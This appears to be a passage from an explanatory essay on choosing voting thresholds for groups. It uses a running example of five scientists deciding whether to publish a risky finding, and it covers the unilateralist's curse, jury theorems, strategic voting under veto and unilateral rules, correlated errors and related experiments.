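When stakes are independent, the size of one member's gain or loss is unrelated to how many others are on her side. The two are related if, for example, members of a small minority tend to have more at stake. For members who are equally likely to gain or lose any given amount, Schmitz and Tröger found that simple majority is the best anonymous rule if stakes are independent. If stakes are positively related in such a way that a member who gains more has more reason to expect that others gain too, simple majority is the best of the rules that make honest voting a dominant strategy. Under other kinds of correlation, it may not be the best.

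Suppose each of the five scientists has 1 at stake, except that when they split three to two, each member of the minority has 2. If the majority gets its way in such a split, its three members gain 1 each and the two in the minority lose 2 each, for a total of −1. Following the minority would be better, but a rule that did so would give people a reason to vote against their own preferences, since an option could win with two votes and lose with three.

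Schmitz and Tröger's alternative is a "weak majority rule", under which a coin toss decides unless one side is large enough. Here the scientists would toss a coin after a three-two split. In this example, K = 2 and K = 4 work as well as the coin toss, because each follows the minority in one kind of three-two split and the majority in the other, and the two kinds are equally likely. All three rules are better than K = 3.

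### When the group can wait or can't go back

The formula treats each vote as final, but scientists who withhold a finding can vote on it again later, when publication may affect them differently. *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) models a group that can adopt a permanent project now or vote again in a second period. The project costs every member c in each period and gives some of them a benefit of 1. Members know whether they benefit in the first period, but those who benefit in the second are chosen again at random.

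K then affects both how many votes the project needs and how members vote in the first period. If c is low, the project is good for the group on average, but a high K could block it in the second period. Waiting is riskier, so even members who lose at first have more reason to accept the project now. If c is high, a high K makes waiting safer because the group will probably reject the project later, so members who gain at first have more reason to wait.

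Both changes help the group, so the best K is higher than it would be for a single final vote. If members are equally likely to benefit or not in each period, and all values of c between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the best threshold is between 64% and 67%, apart from rounding. Simple majority would be best in the same setting if the group had to decide at once.

Messner and Polborn show that being able to wait can make a group worse off, even at the best K, though it never makes a single investor worse off. One reason is that members who lose at first may delay a project that would benefit the group as a whole.

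In *Brexit*, Moldovanu and Rosar (2021) studied a large electorate that votes repeatedly on whether to leave a union, until it decides to leave. The share of people who would gain from leaving changes over time. Staying has extra value because it keeps both options open, but each voter's own stake usually outweighs this in her decision. The group therefore leaves too easily under simple majority.

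Their equations give a specific threshold if we assume the share of people who gain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If people value each period 90% as much as the one before, the electorate should leave only when at least 76% would gain. If they value it only 50% as much, the threshold is 59%.

Simple majority can also lead a group to take an irreversible step that nobody wants. Suppose all voters would prefer that the group never take the step, including those who would gain from it today. If each expects the others to vote for it soon anyway, waiting seems to make little difference, so those who would gain today vote for it. Voting this way is an equilibrium, but a high enough threshold rules it out by making the step less likely to pass early. Moldovanu and Rosar also found that setting the threshold too low can do much more harm than setting it too high.

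The group can instead require a large margin for both final decisions and vote again if neither side reaches it. In Moldovanu and Rosar's model, this arrangement removes the equilibrium in which the group leaves against everyone's wishes, provided people care enough about the future. Nigel Farage, who campaigned for Leave, described something similar before the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. He said that a 52–48 win for Remain would be unfinished business, while a two-thirds win would settle the matter.

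### An experiment on choosing K

Engelmann and colleagues tested whether people choose the right K for a group of five. They showed each of 130 participants 21 sets of possible gains and losses, with their probabilities, and asked them to choose a K for each set. The groups then voted on three randomly picked sets, each time using the K that one randomly chosen member had proposed. Participants learned their own stakes only after the rule was fixed, and they received €15 plus or minus what they gained or lost in the votes.

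| Best K | Average K proposed | Share who proposed the best K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 39% |
| 2 | 2.59 | 27% |
| 3 | 3.08 | 35% |
| 4 | 3.60 | 24% |
| 5 | 3.90 | 48% |

People adjusted K in the right direction but not far enough. Some of this pull towards the middle comes from the limits of the scale, because any mistake is too low when the best K is 5. But when the best K was 1 or 5, nearly a fifth of proposals were on the wrong side of simple majority. Only one participant chose the best K all 21 times.

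The participants did not particularly favor simple majority, choosing it only about a third of the time even when it was best. The probability of losing seems to have misled many of them. When each person could gain or lose €2.50, the best K was 3 whatever the odds, but the average proposal rose from 2.45 when the chance of a loss was one third to 2.96 when it was one half and 3.75 when it was two thirds.

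Over all 21 problems, these choices would have cost a group an average of €24.52 of the €63.89 it could expect with the best rules. In each problem where a veto was best, the veto gave the group an expected total of only €0.53. The proposed rules did €1.47 worse on average, so the group would have lost money.

In the votes, 85% of choices matched the voter's own stake. Each person earned an average of €0.24 per vote. The average would have been €0.26 if everyone had voted in her own interest under the same rules, and €0.49 if the groups had also used the best K.

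## What goes wrong when members simply vote their own estimates?

Suppose the five scientists share the same values, but none is certain whether publishing a finding would do more good than harm. The group can publish a harmful finding or withhold a good one, and K affects how often it makes each mistake.

Bostrom and colleagues use a simple model of this situation. An action has a true value, V, which is positive if the action does more good than harm. Each of the N members estimates V with an independent random error and favours action if her estimate is above zero. If V is negative and each member has a probability p of getting a positive estimate, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

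### The K-th highest estimate decides

The group acts exactly when the K-th highest estimate is above zero. The decision therefore depends on the highest estimate at K = 1 and the lowest at K = N, and both are misleading even if no individual is biased. If the errors of the five scientists follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest estimate is on average 1.16 above the true value and the lowest is 1.16 below it. The second-highest is on average 0.50 too high, and only the middle one is right on average.

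If publication has a true value of −1, each scientist has a probability of 0.159 of thinking it is positive. If the true value is +1, she is equally likely to make the opposite mistake. The group's chances of error are:

| K | Wrongly publishes when V = −1 | Wrongly withholds when V = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.578 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.181 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 0.181 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 0.578 |

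The group is more than three times as likely as one scientist deciding alone to publish the harmful finding under the unilateral rule, but only a fifth as likely under simple majority.

When K = 1, the group acts too often. This is the unilateralist's curse, and it gets worse as the group grows. When V = −1, the probability that someone wrongly acts is about 50% with four members and 97% with 20. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, each of 20 countries can cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead. Bostrom and colleagues compare the curse to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

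A clear historical case is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. A less clear case is Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who realised in 1939 that uranium could produce a very powerful explosion. He kept this to himself until war broke out, then told colleagues because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb. This set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

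The last column of the table shows the blocking form of the curse. At K = 5, a good finding stays secret whenever the most pessimistic scientist underestimates it badly enough. Treaties that every signatory must ratify have the same problem, as do votes in the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. For example, when the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements in 2011, it appealed to the common good, arguing that the resolution would impede peace talks.

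To compare the rules overall, we need to know how often good and bad proposals come up. Suppose the true values of proposals also follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that not acting is worth 0. The average value per proposal is then:

| Who decides | Average value |
|---|---|
| Five members, K = 1 or K = 5 | 0.21 |
| One member alone | 0.28 |
| Five members, K = 2 or K = 4 | 0.32 |
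| Five members, K = 3 | 0.35 |
| Five members who average their estimates | 0.36 |
| Someone who knows the true value | 0.40 |

Under both the unilateral rule and the veto rule, five well-meaning members do worse than any one of them would do alone. Bostrom and colleagues make a similar comparison with a rule that lets the tallest member decide, which is arbitrary but removes the unilateralist's curse. They find that a majority vote comes close to the best possible result.

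### Juries, hierarchies and polyarchies

Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) is the classic argument that larger groups decide better. If each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and their errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right in a larger group (comparing odd sizes), and the majority's probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. In the example above, simple majority is wrong 3.1% of the time with five scientists and 0.4% of the time with 11.

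Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse the obverse of this theorem. The middle estimate tends to get closer to the truth as members join, while the highest estimate gets further from it. With 11 scientists, the unilateral rule leads to wrongful publication 85% of the time when V = −1, and the veto rule leads to wrongful withholding 85% of the time when V = +1.

Large groups can also benefit from thresholds other than a simple majority. If each member is right with probability 0.84, about 84% of a large group will favour a good action and about 16% will favour a bad one. If K is a fixed share of the group between these two figures, the probability of either kind of error approaches zero as the group grows. A two-thirds rule therefore works here, but it would fail if members were right only 60% of the time, because good actions would rarely get enough votes.

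*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies the same trade-off in organisations by comparing three ways to approve projects. In a polyarchy, any one of several people can approve a project (K = 1). In a hierarchy, a project must pass every level (K = N). A committee can set K anywhere in between. In a committee of fixed size, requiring more approvals means accepting fewer bad projects but rejecting more good ones.

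Sah and Stiglitz also consider the cost of evaluating projects, which can favour the extreme rules. In a hierarchy, members review a project one after another and stop at the first rejection. Five scientists reviewing a finding this way do only 1.2 reviews on average when V = −1 and 3.6 when V = +1. A five-member committee needs at least three reviews to reach a majority. If most proposals are bad and reviewing them is expensive, a chain of vetoes may be better despite its extra errors.

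An organisation can also change how convincing the evidence must be. *The Efficiency of Mediocrity* (Kretschmer and Jaspersen, 2020) models hierarchies and polyarchies with the same kind of normally distributed errors as in the curse, but each evaluator approves a project only if her estimate exceeds a bar the organisation sets. If the five scientists keep K = 1 but raise the bar from 0 to 1.5, they wrongly publish 3.1% of the time when V = −1, the same as under simple majority. But they wrongly withhold 16% of the time when V = +1, compared with 3.1% under simple majority. A higher bar removes much of the harm but wastes information, because the decision still depends only on the most optimistic member's estimate.

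### The best K for a group that votes its signals

In the examples so far, the two mistakes were equally bad. A group that considers one worse should choose a different K. Suppose publication is equally likely to be good or bad, and each scientist independently gets a signal that is right with probability p. Everyone votes informatively, following her own signal. The group wants to publish if the probability that publication is good is at least q, its evidence threshold.

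Each vote for publication multiplies the odds that publication is good by p/(1 − p), and each vote against divides them by the same number. If k of the N members vote for publication, the votes against cancel N − k of the votes in favour, so the odds are:

(p/(1 − p))^(2k − N)

The group should publish if these odds are at least q/(1 − q). Taking logarithms, the best K is the smallest whole number for which

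(2K − N) × ln(p/(1 − p)) ≥ ln(q/(1 − q))

If publication isn't equally likely to be good or bad beforehand, the logarithm of the prior odds is added to the left side.

For five scientists whose signals are right 70% of the time, the votes imply the following probabilities:

| Votes to publish | Probability that publication is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 0.073 |
| 2 | 0.300 |
| 3 | 0.700 |
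| 4 | 0.927 |
| 5 | 0.986 |

The best K is the one in the first row where the probability reaches q. It is 3 at q = 0.5, 4 at q = 0.9 and 5 at q = 0.95. If q is above 0.986, even a unanimous vote isn't enough evidence, and the group should never publish.

Choosing the wrong K can be worse than never publishing. At q = 0.9, the loss is 0.9 for wrongly publishing and 0.1 for wrongly withholding. The average loss is 0.037 at K = 4, 0.043 at K = 5 and 0.082 at K = 3, compared with 0.05 for never publishing. Simple majority, the rule the jury theorem supports, is therefore a poor choice for a cautious group of this size.

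In this example, a veto is best only in a narrow range, when wrongly publishing is between about 13 and 69 times as bad as wrongly withholding. With 11 scientists, the range is about 2,050 to 11,200 times. The range rises much faster with group size than under private values. In a group of 20 with private values, a veto was best if a loser lost more than 19 times what a winner gained. With common values and 70% accurate signals, wrongly acting would have to be more than four million times as bad as wrongly not acting for a veto to be best. This is because 19 votes to one are overwhelming evidence if the signals are independent, whereas under private values the one opponent is right about her own loss.

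The same calculation applies to the unilateral rule, with the signs reversed. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* similarly finds that hierarchies and polyarchies are both usually suboptimal systems for organisations.

More accurate members also make moderate values of K more attractive. With five scientists, simple majority is best for any q between 0.3 and 0.7 if signals are right 70% of the time, and that range widens to between 0.1 and 0.9 if signals are right 90% of the time.

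### Errors that members share

The independence assumption matters a great deal. Five scientists in one laboratory may all rely on the same flawed measurement or have learned the same mistaken theory. Suppose half the variance of each scientist's error comes from a source that all five share, so that the correlation between any two errors is 0.5. Each scientist is still wrong with probability 0.159, but the group's chances of wrongly publishing when V = −1 change:

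| K | Independent errors | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.578 | 0.414 | 0.159 |
| 2 | 0.181 | 0.211 | 0.159 |
| 3 | 0.031 | 0.106 | 0.159 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 0.047 | 0.159 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 0.015 | 0.159 |

Shared errors weaken the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic member is less of an outlier. They also weaken the protection that a higher K gives. Simple majority becomes more than three times as likely to lead to wrongful publication than with independent errors, and unanimity about 150 times as likely. When all errors are shared, the five scientists have the same estimate, so K makes no difference.

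When members share some of their errors, adding more members no longer solves the problem. With half-shared errors, the chance that a majority wrongly publishes falls only to about 8%, however large the group. Bostrom and colleagues therefore expect majority voting to reduce members' biases only if those biases are at least partly independent.

Shared errors also change the best K. Suppose V is equally likely to be −1 or +1. After a four-to-one vote to publish, the probability that publication is good is 0.993 if errors are independent but only 0.86 if they are half shared. A cautious group with q = 0.9 should therefore raise K from 4 to 5. For a bold group with q = 0.1, the best K falls from 2 to 1. When errors are shared, each vote carries less evidence, so it takes a more lopsided result to overcome a strong preference for caution or action. A veto can make sense for a small, cautious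 group whose members think alike, even though their agreement is weaker evidence.

### How people behave when they can act alone

The curse would matter less if people who can act alone were cautious enough to allow for it. Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, tested whether they are in eight experiments with 1,518 participants. In some, elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges responded to scenarios. In others, laypeople played games for money. Everyone who could impose a risky event had the same goal but different information about whether the event would serve it. Lewis and colleagues also cite a real case in which one team synthesised and published the horsepox genome, even though other researchers might have held back for fear of helping someone make a biological weapon.

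People generally imposed events too often. Many imposed an event that looked only slightly better than the alternative on their own information, even though others might know more. People also sometimes declined to impose an event that seemed desirable, because they disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, but this tendency was usually weaker. People over-imposed less when only a few could impose the event and they knew the stakes were high.

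In one of the games, one of two boxes, A or B, contained a prize worth either one cent or one dollar. Each player received a private signal pointing to one box, with a stated probability of being right between 51% and 100%. The group opened box A unless at least one player chose B. Each player set a threshold in advance and chose B only if her signal pointed there with at least that probability.

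Baldava, in *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation of this game, approximates the players' average thresholds with a simple formula. It also approximates the threshold that players would use in a Nash equilibrium:

| Players | Average threshold, one-cent prize | Average threshold, one-dollar prize | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| 10 | 76% | 80% | 90% |
| 40 | 77% | 81% | 96% |

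The equilibrium doesn't depend on the size of the prize, but people were more cautious when more money was at stake. In groups of three playing for a dollar, they were a little too cautious on average. In larger groups, they should have been far more cautious but hardly adjusted.

The formulas in Baldava's simulation imply that 40 players with a one-cent prize would wrongly open box B in about 95% of the rounds where the prize was in A, compared with about 5% if they used the equilibrium threshold. These rates are projections from fitted averages, but moderate errors in the fit would not close the gap. The players erred mostly by failing to consider how many other people could also act. To take this into account, they would have had to ask when their own choice made a difference.

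### Dissidents and whistleblowers

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that much of what people now see as progress came from dissidents and visionaries whose contemporaries opposed them. If unilateral action is so prone to error, we would expect history to contain many cases where it did harm instead. One dissident they discuss is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history showing how hopeless the US military position in Vietnam was. Most of the people with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them would do more harm than good, so a majority vote among them would have kept the papers secret.

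Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures, especially if the successes were rarer but more dramatic. They add that in Ellsberg's case the group with access may have been the wrong electorate, since many outsiders might have voted for the leak. They also question whether the model's assumption of common values holds here. Officials who had helped make the policy had personal reasons to keep the papers secret, so their silence was weak evidence about the public good.

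Their most important reply is that the curse may have offset a bias toward deferring to authority. If most people deferred too much, a rule that let the boldest person act could have brought the amount of action closer to the right level.

Suppose deference makes each of the five scientists underestimate the value of publication by 1.16, the amount by which the highest of five estimates is normally too high. The two biases then cancel out on average at K = 1. The group wrongly publishes 7% of the time when V = −1 and wrongly withholds 6% of the time when V = +1. Under simple majority, it almost never publishes the harmful finding, but it withholds the good one 62% of the time.

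This reply saves the theory but makes it harder to apply, because a group that raises K to prevent the curse needs to know that its members aren't already too reluctant to act. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that this reluctance has weakened in science since the Enlightenment, because scientists now win prizes for being original and first. That is plausible for publishing a new result but less convincing for whistleblowers, who can still lose their jobs or go to prison.

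Existing institutions can also make individual errors less harmful. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but points out that many institutions already allow for over-optimism. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to find such problems. An entrepreneur may be wrong to expect success, but society can still benefit when many people try. In these cases, K = 1 applies only to the first step, and others can stop the project later.

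Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where such safeguards are missing, as with small risks of extreme disaster, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. His example of poor regulation is leaded petrol, since governments in the 1920s had little ability to control pollution. His example of an extreme risk is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous. Scientists had assessed it through the usual internal reviews and reviews by colleagues with similar priorities, which were not designed for risks of that size.

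## Does a member who asks when her vote matters still vote her own evidence?

Most players in the box game didn't allow for how many others could also act. A scientist who does ask when her own vote matters will see that it changes the result only if exactly K − 1 of her colleagues vote for publication. If they vote informatively, she can work out what signals they must have had in that case, which gives her evidence beyond her own signal.

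Suppose publication is as likely to be good as bad, each of the five scientists has a signal that is right with probability p = 0.7, and all of them have an evidence threshold of q = 0.5. One of them gets an unfavourable signal. Under the veto rule (K = 5), she is pivotal only if all four colleagues vote yes, which means that all four had favourable signals. Counting her own signal, the favourable signals outnumber the unfavourable by three, so the odds that publication is good are (0.7/0.3)^3, or 12.7 to 1, a probability of 0.927. This is above her threshold of 0.5, so she should vote yes, against her own signal.

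She doesn't have to know how the others will vote. If any of them votes no, her yes does no harm, so she can act as if all four had voted yes.

Under the unilateral rule (K = 1), being pivotal is instead evidence against publication. A scientist with a favourable signal is pivotal only if all four colleagues stay silent, which means that all four had unfavourable signals. Unfavourable signals then outnumber favourable ones by three, so the probability that publication is good is 0.073, and she should stay silent too.

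| K | Colleagues with favourable signals when she is pivotal | Probability that publication is good if her signal is unfavourable | Probability if her signal is favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 4 | 0.014 | 0.073 |
| 2 | 1 of 4 | 0.073 | 0.300 |
| 3 | 2 of 4 | 0.300 | 0.700 |
| 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.700 | 0.927 |
| 5 | 4 of 4 | 0.927 | 0.986 |

The two probabilities lie on opposite sides of 0.5 only at K = 3. Her colleagues' signals then cancel out, so her vote depends on her own signal.

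### Informative voting requires the best K

For any K, informative voting is an equilibrium if q lies between the two probabilities in the row for K. A scientist whose vote is pivotal then wants to vote no if her signal is unfavourable and yes if it is favourable. With q = 0.9, for example, this condition holds only at K = 4.

The same K is also best for a group that votes informatively. The best K is the smallest number of favourable signals that justifies action, so K signals must be enough and K − 1 too few. A pivotal scientist faces the same two comparisons, because the group has K favourable signals if hers is favourable and K − 1 if it isn't. Austen-Smith and Banks pointed out in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996) that most proofs of the jury theorem had assumed informative voting, which is generally not an equilibrium.

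*Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich 2002) gives a short proof that one half of the equivalence holds for any voting rule. If a group has the best possible rule for informative votes, no member can improve the result by voting differently. If one could, the group could get the same improvement by keeping her vote informative and building her departure into the rule, so the original rule would not have been the best.

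A group with the wrong K requires too many or too few votes, and its members also have reason to vote against their own evidence. Such votes partly correct for the wrong K, but they are less informative.

*Committee decisions* shows that informative voting is an equilibrium under the best rule even when members' thresholds differ, as long as the members are similar enough in their beliefs and in how they weigh the two errors. At K = 3, it is an equilibrium for the five scientists if all their thresholds are between 0.3 and 0.7.

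### The veto rule with strategic members

At K = 5 and q = 0.5, informative voting is not an equilibrium, because scientists with unfavourable signals would rather vote yes. Everyone always voting yes is not an equilibrium either. A scientist with an unfavourable signal would then learn nothing about the others' signals from being pivotal, so she would follow her own evidence and vote no.

Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer solved this problem in 1998 for juries, where "act" means "convict". In their equilibrium, members with favourable signals always vote yes, and members with unfavourable signals vote yes with some probability m. The probability that a member votes yes is then:

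- g = p + (1 − p)m if action is good
- b = (1 − p) + pm if action is bad

A member with an unfavourable signal randomises only if she is indifferent between her two votes. When she is pivotal, the other N − 1 members have all voted yes, so the odds that action is good must equal the odds at her threshold:

((1 − p)/p) × (g/b)^(N−1) = q/(1 − q)

Let h stand for the ratio g/b that satisfies this equation. Then:

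h = (qp/((1 − q)(1 − p)))^(1/(N−1))

m = (p − h(1 − p))/(hp − (1 − p))

For the five scientists, h is 1.236 and m is 0.58, so a scientist with an unfavourable signal votes yes more often than not. The results under three arrangements are:

| Rule and voting | Wrongful publication | Wrongful withholding |
|---|---|---|
| K = 5, informative voting | 0.002 | 0.832 |
| K = 5, strategic voting | 0.178 | 0.488 |
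| K = 3, informative voting | 0.163 | 0.163 |

Under the veto rule, strategic voting lowers the group's average error from 42% to 33%. But it also removes the protection a veto is supposed to give, since the scientists are slightly more likely to publish a harmful finding than under simple majority. They are also three times as likely to withhold a good one.

Adding members doesn't help. As N grows, m approaches 1, because the knowledge that hundreds of others voted yes would outweigh any one signal unless those votes meant very little. The error rates approach:

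- Wrongful action: ((1 − q)(1 − p)/(qp))^(p/(2p−1))
- Wrongful inaction: 1 − ((1 − q)(1 − p)/(qp))^((1−p)/(2p−1))

With p = 0.7 and q = 0.5, a very large group acts 22.7% of the time when action is bad and fails to act 47.0% of the time when it is good. Both errors are common because even a very large group casts few no votes, on average about 1.5 when action is bad and 0.6 when it is good. A single no vote blocks action, so chance plays a large part in both cases. The average error rate is 35%, compared with 30% for one member deciding alone.

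Duggan and Martinelli (1998), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, show that members randomise their votes because only two signals are possible. If evidence varies in strength, each member can instead vote yes whenever her evidence is above a cut-off. Under a veto rule, the cut-off is low, so members vote yes even on mildly unfavourable evidence and vote no only when it is strongly unfavourable.

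The model also assumes that members can't talk before they vote. Peter Coughlan objected that if members want the same thing and each receives one of only two possible signals, a single straw poll would let them share all their signals.

### The unilateral rule as the mirror image

Since a veto is unilateral action for the other side, the same equations describe the unilateral rule with "act" and "don't act" exchanged. Members with unfavourable signals now always stay silent, and those with favourable signals act with some probability v. A member is pivotal when all the others stay silent, and she is indifferent when:

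(p/(1 − p)) × ((1 − pv)/(1 − (1 − p)v))^(N−1) = q/(1 − q)

With p = 0.7 and q = 0.5, each of the five scientists publishes 42% of the time when her signal is favourable. Together they publish a harmful finding with probability 0.49 and withhold a good one with probability 0.18. If each always followed her signal, these probabilities would be 0.83 and 0.002.

Under unilateral action, the veto rule's two limits are swapped, so in a very large group wrongful action approaches 47.0% and wrongful inaction 22.7%. The unilateralist's curse is therefore much weaker among members who ask when their choice matters, but they still do badly, and better evidence only partly solves the problem. Even if signals are right 90% of the time, a very large group acts wrongly 24% of the time when action is bad, compared with 10% for one member alone.

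When K = 1, a member's vote matters only if nobody else votes to act. The others' votes are then never evidence for acting, so she can't be more confident than her own signal makes her. If q, the confidence she needs to act, is above p, nobody acts.

Armstrong's (2012) *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* gives a general reason to expect this kind of restraint. When identical members share the same values, can't communicate and must all use the same strategy, the best strategy they can share is always a Nash equilibrium, so no member can do better by changing hers alone. If all of them changed that strategy slightly in the same way, each would be responsible for an equal share of the effect. The total effect can't be an improvement, so one member's small change can't be either. A large change by one member can't help if a small one doesn't, because the expected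 result is linear in her probabilities.

Members therefore don't have to choose between what is best for the group and what is individually rational. But the incentive to stick to the plan can be weak. Armstrong shows that if the best strategy involves randomising, any one member can change her own probabilities without affecting the expected result. A scientist who always published on a favourable signal would do no harm on average if the other four still published on one only 42% of the time. If all five reasoned this way, they would again publish wrongly 83% of the time.

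### Twelve members at every K

Feddersen and Pesendorfer also compared all the rules for a jury of 12, with p = 0.8 and q = 0.9. The members consider wrongful action nine times as bad as wrongful inaction. The table shows equilibria recomputed from their model, assuming all members use the same strategy.

| K | Chance of a yes vote on a favourable signal | Chance of a yes vote on an unfavourable signal | Wrongful action | Wrongful inaction |
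|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.0196 | 0.782 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.0333 | 0.406 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.0277 | 0.206 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.0185 | 0.095 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.0103 | 0.037 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.0039 | 0.019 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.0011 | 0.067 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.0025 | 0.135 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.0045 | 0.245 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.0067 | 0.411 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.0069 | 0.655 |

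The original table gives 0.0159 for wrongful action at K = 2, but this appears to be a misprint.

K = 7 is the best rule for informative votes because seven favourable signals and five unfavourable ones give odds of 16 to 1, above the 9 to 1 that members require, while six of each give only even odds. Members therefore vote informatively at K = 7 and under no other rule in the table.

When K is below 7, members with favourable signals hold back because too few others have to agree with them. At K = 1, they hold back completely, because the probability that action is good given one favourable signal alone is 0.8, below the 0.9 needed to act, and the others' silence can't raise it.

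When K is above 7, members with unfavourable signals start to vote yes. Raising K from 7 to 8 cuts the rate of wrongful action by almost three quarters, but each further increase makes both wrongful action and wrongful inaction more common. At K = 12, the group wrongly acts more often than at K = 7 and wrongly fails to act 34 times as often. If we weight the errors by how bad the members consider them, the average loss is about 13 times as large as at K = 7.

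If the 12 members always followed their signals, a veto would cut the probability of wrongful action to about four in a billion, but it would also block 93% of good actions. The protection against wrongful action disappears because members don't want to block so many good actions, and each can see that a lone unfavourable signal against 11 favourable ones is probably wrong.

Duggan and Martinelli show that this part of the example generalizes. Under the conditions of their model with two possible signals, unanimity leads to more wrongful action than simple majority or any other supermajority rule. They find the same pattern in an example where the strength of the evidence follows an exponential distribution, and there the two error rates under unanimity don't depend on the number of members.

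### Why large groups do well at any fixed fraction

Suppose K is a fixed share t of the group, such as two thirds. For every t strictly between 0 and 1, in the equilibrium where votes depend on signals, the probabilities of both errors approach zero as N grows, even when informative voting would fail.

The reason again comes from the pivotal case. A member is pivotal when a share of about t of the others vote yes. How much more likely this is if action is good than if it is bad depends on the ratio

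((g/b)^t × ((1 − g)/(1 − b))^(1−t))^N

where g and b are again the probabilities of a yes vote when action is good and when it is bad. If the expression inside the outer brackets stayed above 1 as N grew, being pivotal would become overwhelming evidence for action, and everyone would vote yes. If it stayed below 1, everyone would vote no. Members can keep using their signals only if it approaches 1, so that x^t × (1 − x)^(1−t) has nearly the same value at x = g as at x = b.

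That function rises until x = t and then falls, so g and b must lie on opposite sides of t. In a large group, the share of yes votes therefore exceeds the required share when action is good and falls below it when action is bad.

For example, suppose an action needs two thirds of the votes and each member's signal is right 60% of the time. If all members of a large group vote their signals, good actions get only about 60% support and usually fail. If members vote strategically and q = 0.5, those with unfavourable signals vote yes about a third of the time, which raises support to 73% for good actions and 60% for bad ones. Two thirds lies between these, and with 300 members the probabilities of rejecting a good action and of passing a bad one are each about 0.6%.

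Under unanimity, t = 1 and the function is x, which has no peak. So g and b can give nearly the same value only if they are nearly equal, in which case little can be learned from the votes. The same problem arises under the unilateral rule, where t = 0.

Very high thresholds can share the weakness of unanimity. Di Tillio and colleagues point out that this depends on whether the number of no votes needed to block action grows with the group. If a group of 1,000 requires 998 yes votes, three members can block action, so the decision depends on the three least favourable signals. If three members can always block action, enlarging the group doesn't by itself make the rule reliable.

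Di Tillio and colleagues also show that extreme rules can work in large groups if individual evidence can be arbitrarily strong. A veto can then work because some member will probably have near-conclusive evidence against a bad action. Members never have evidence that strong in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, where signals take only two values.

The difference is large even in small groups. If the estimates of the five scientists in the earlier example have normally distributed errors and the true value is either −1 or +1, an estimate far below zero is very strong evidence of harm. If the two values are equally likely and the two kinds of wrong decision are equally bad, scientists with a veto should vote yes whenever their estimate is above −1.14, while under the unilateral rule they should publish only if it is above 1.14.

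| K | Cut-off | Wrongful publication | Wrongful withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (own estimate) | 0.578 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 1.14 (strategic) | 0.078 | 0.053 |
| 3 | 0 (both) | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 0 (own estimate) | 0.0001 | 0.578 |
| 5 | −1.14 (strategic) | 0.053 | 0.078 |

Strategic voting removes most of the curse here, though simple majority is still better. With 100 members and a veto, wrongful publication falls to 0.5% and wrongful withholding to 1.4%. If each member knew only whether her estimate was above or below zero, the limits would be 13% and 32%.

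The damage a veto does depends partly on the kind of evidence members have. A veto is more defensible if one member might discover a decisive flaw than if everyone has only a weak impression. Likewise, unilateral action is more defensible if one member might have proof that the action is safe and useful.

### Members who take different roles

In the equilibria so far, every member uses the same strategy. Armstrong notes that members could probably do better if they had different roles. *Efficient equilibria in common interest voting games* (Kawamura and Vlaseros, 2024) works out the best roles for members with equally accurate signals.

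In the best equilibrium, some members vote according to their own signals and the rest always vote the same way, regardless of their signals. The fixed votes offset any excessive advantage that the rule gives to one option. Kawamura and Vlaseros show that the group should never have fixed votes on both sides. Two opposing fixed votes would cancel out, and the group would do better if those two members followed their signals.

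If one member of a group with a veto follows her signal while everyone else votes yes, then with p = 0.7 and q = 0.5, wrongful action and wrongful inaction each have a probability of 30%, whatever the size of the group. The average error is therefore lower than in the symmetric equilibrium, where it is 33% for five scientists and 35% for a very large group. If two members follow their signals, the average error is still 30%, but wrongful action falls to 9% and wrongful inaction rises to 51%.

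At K = 4, two of the five scientists can always vote yes, so publication needs votes from two of the other three, a simple majority of that smaller group. More generally, when q = 0.5 and K is above a simple majority, 2K − N − 1 members can always vote yes, and a simple majority of the remaining 2(N − K) + 1 decides. Each extra vote required therefore removes two members' evidence from the decision. About two thirds of a large group still contribute evidence under a two-thirds rule, while only one member does under a veto.

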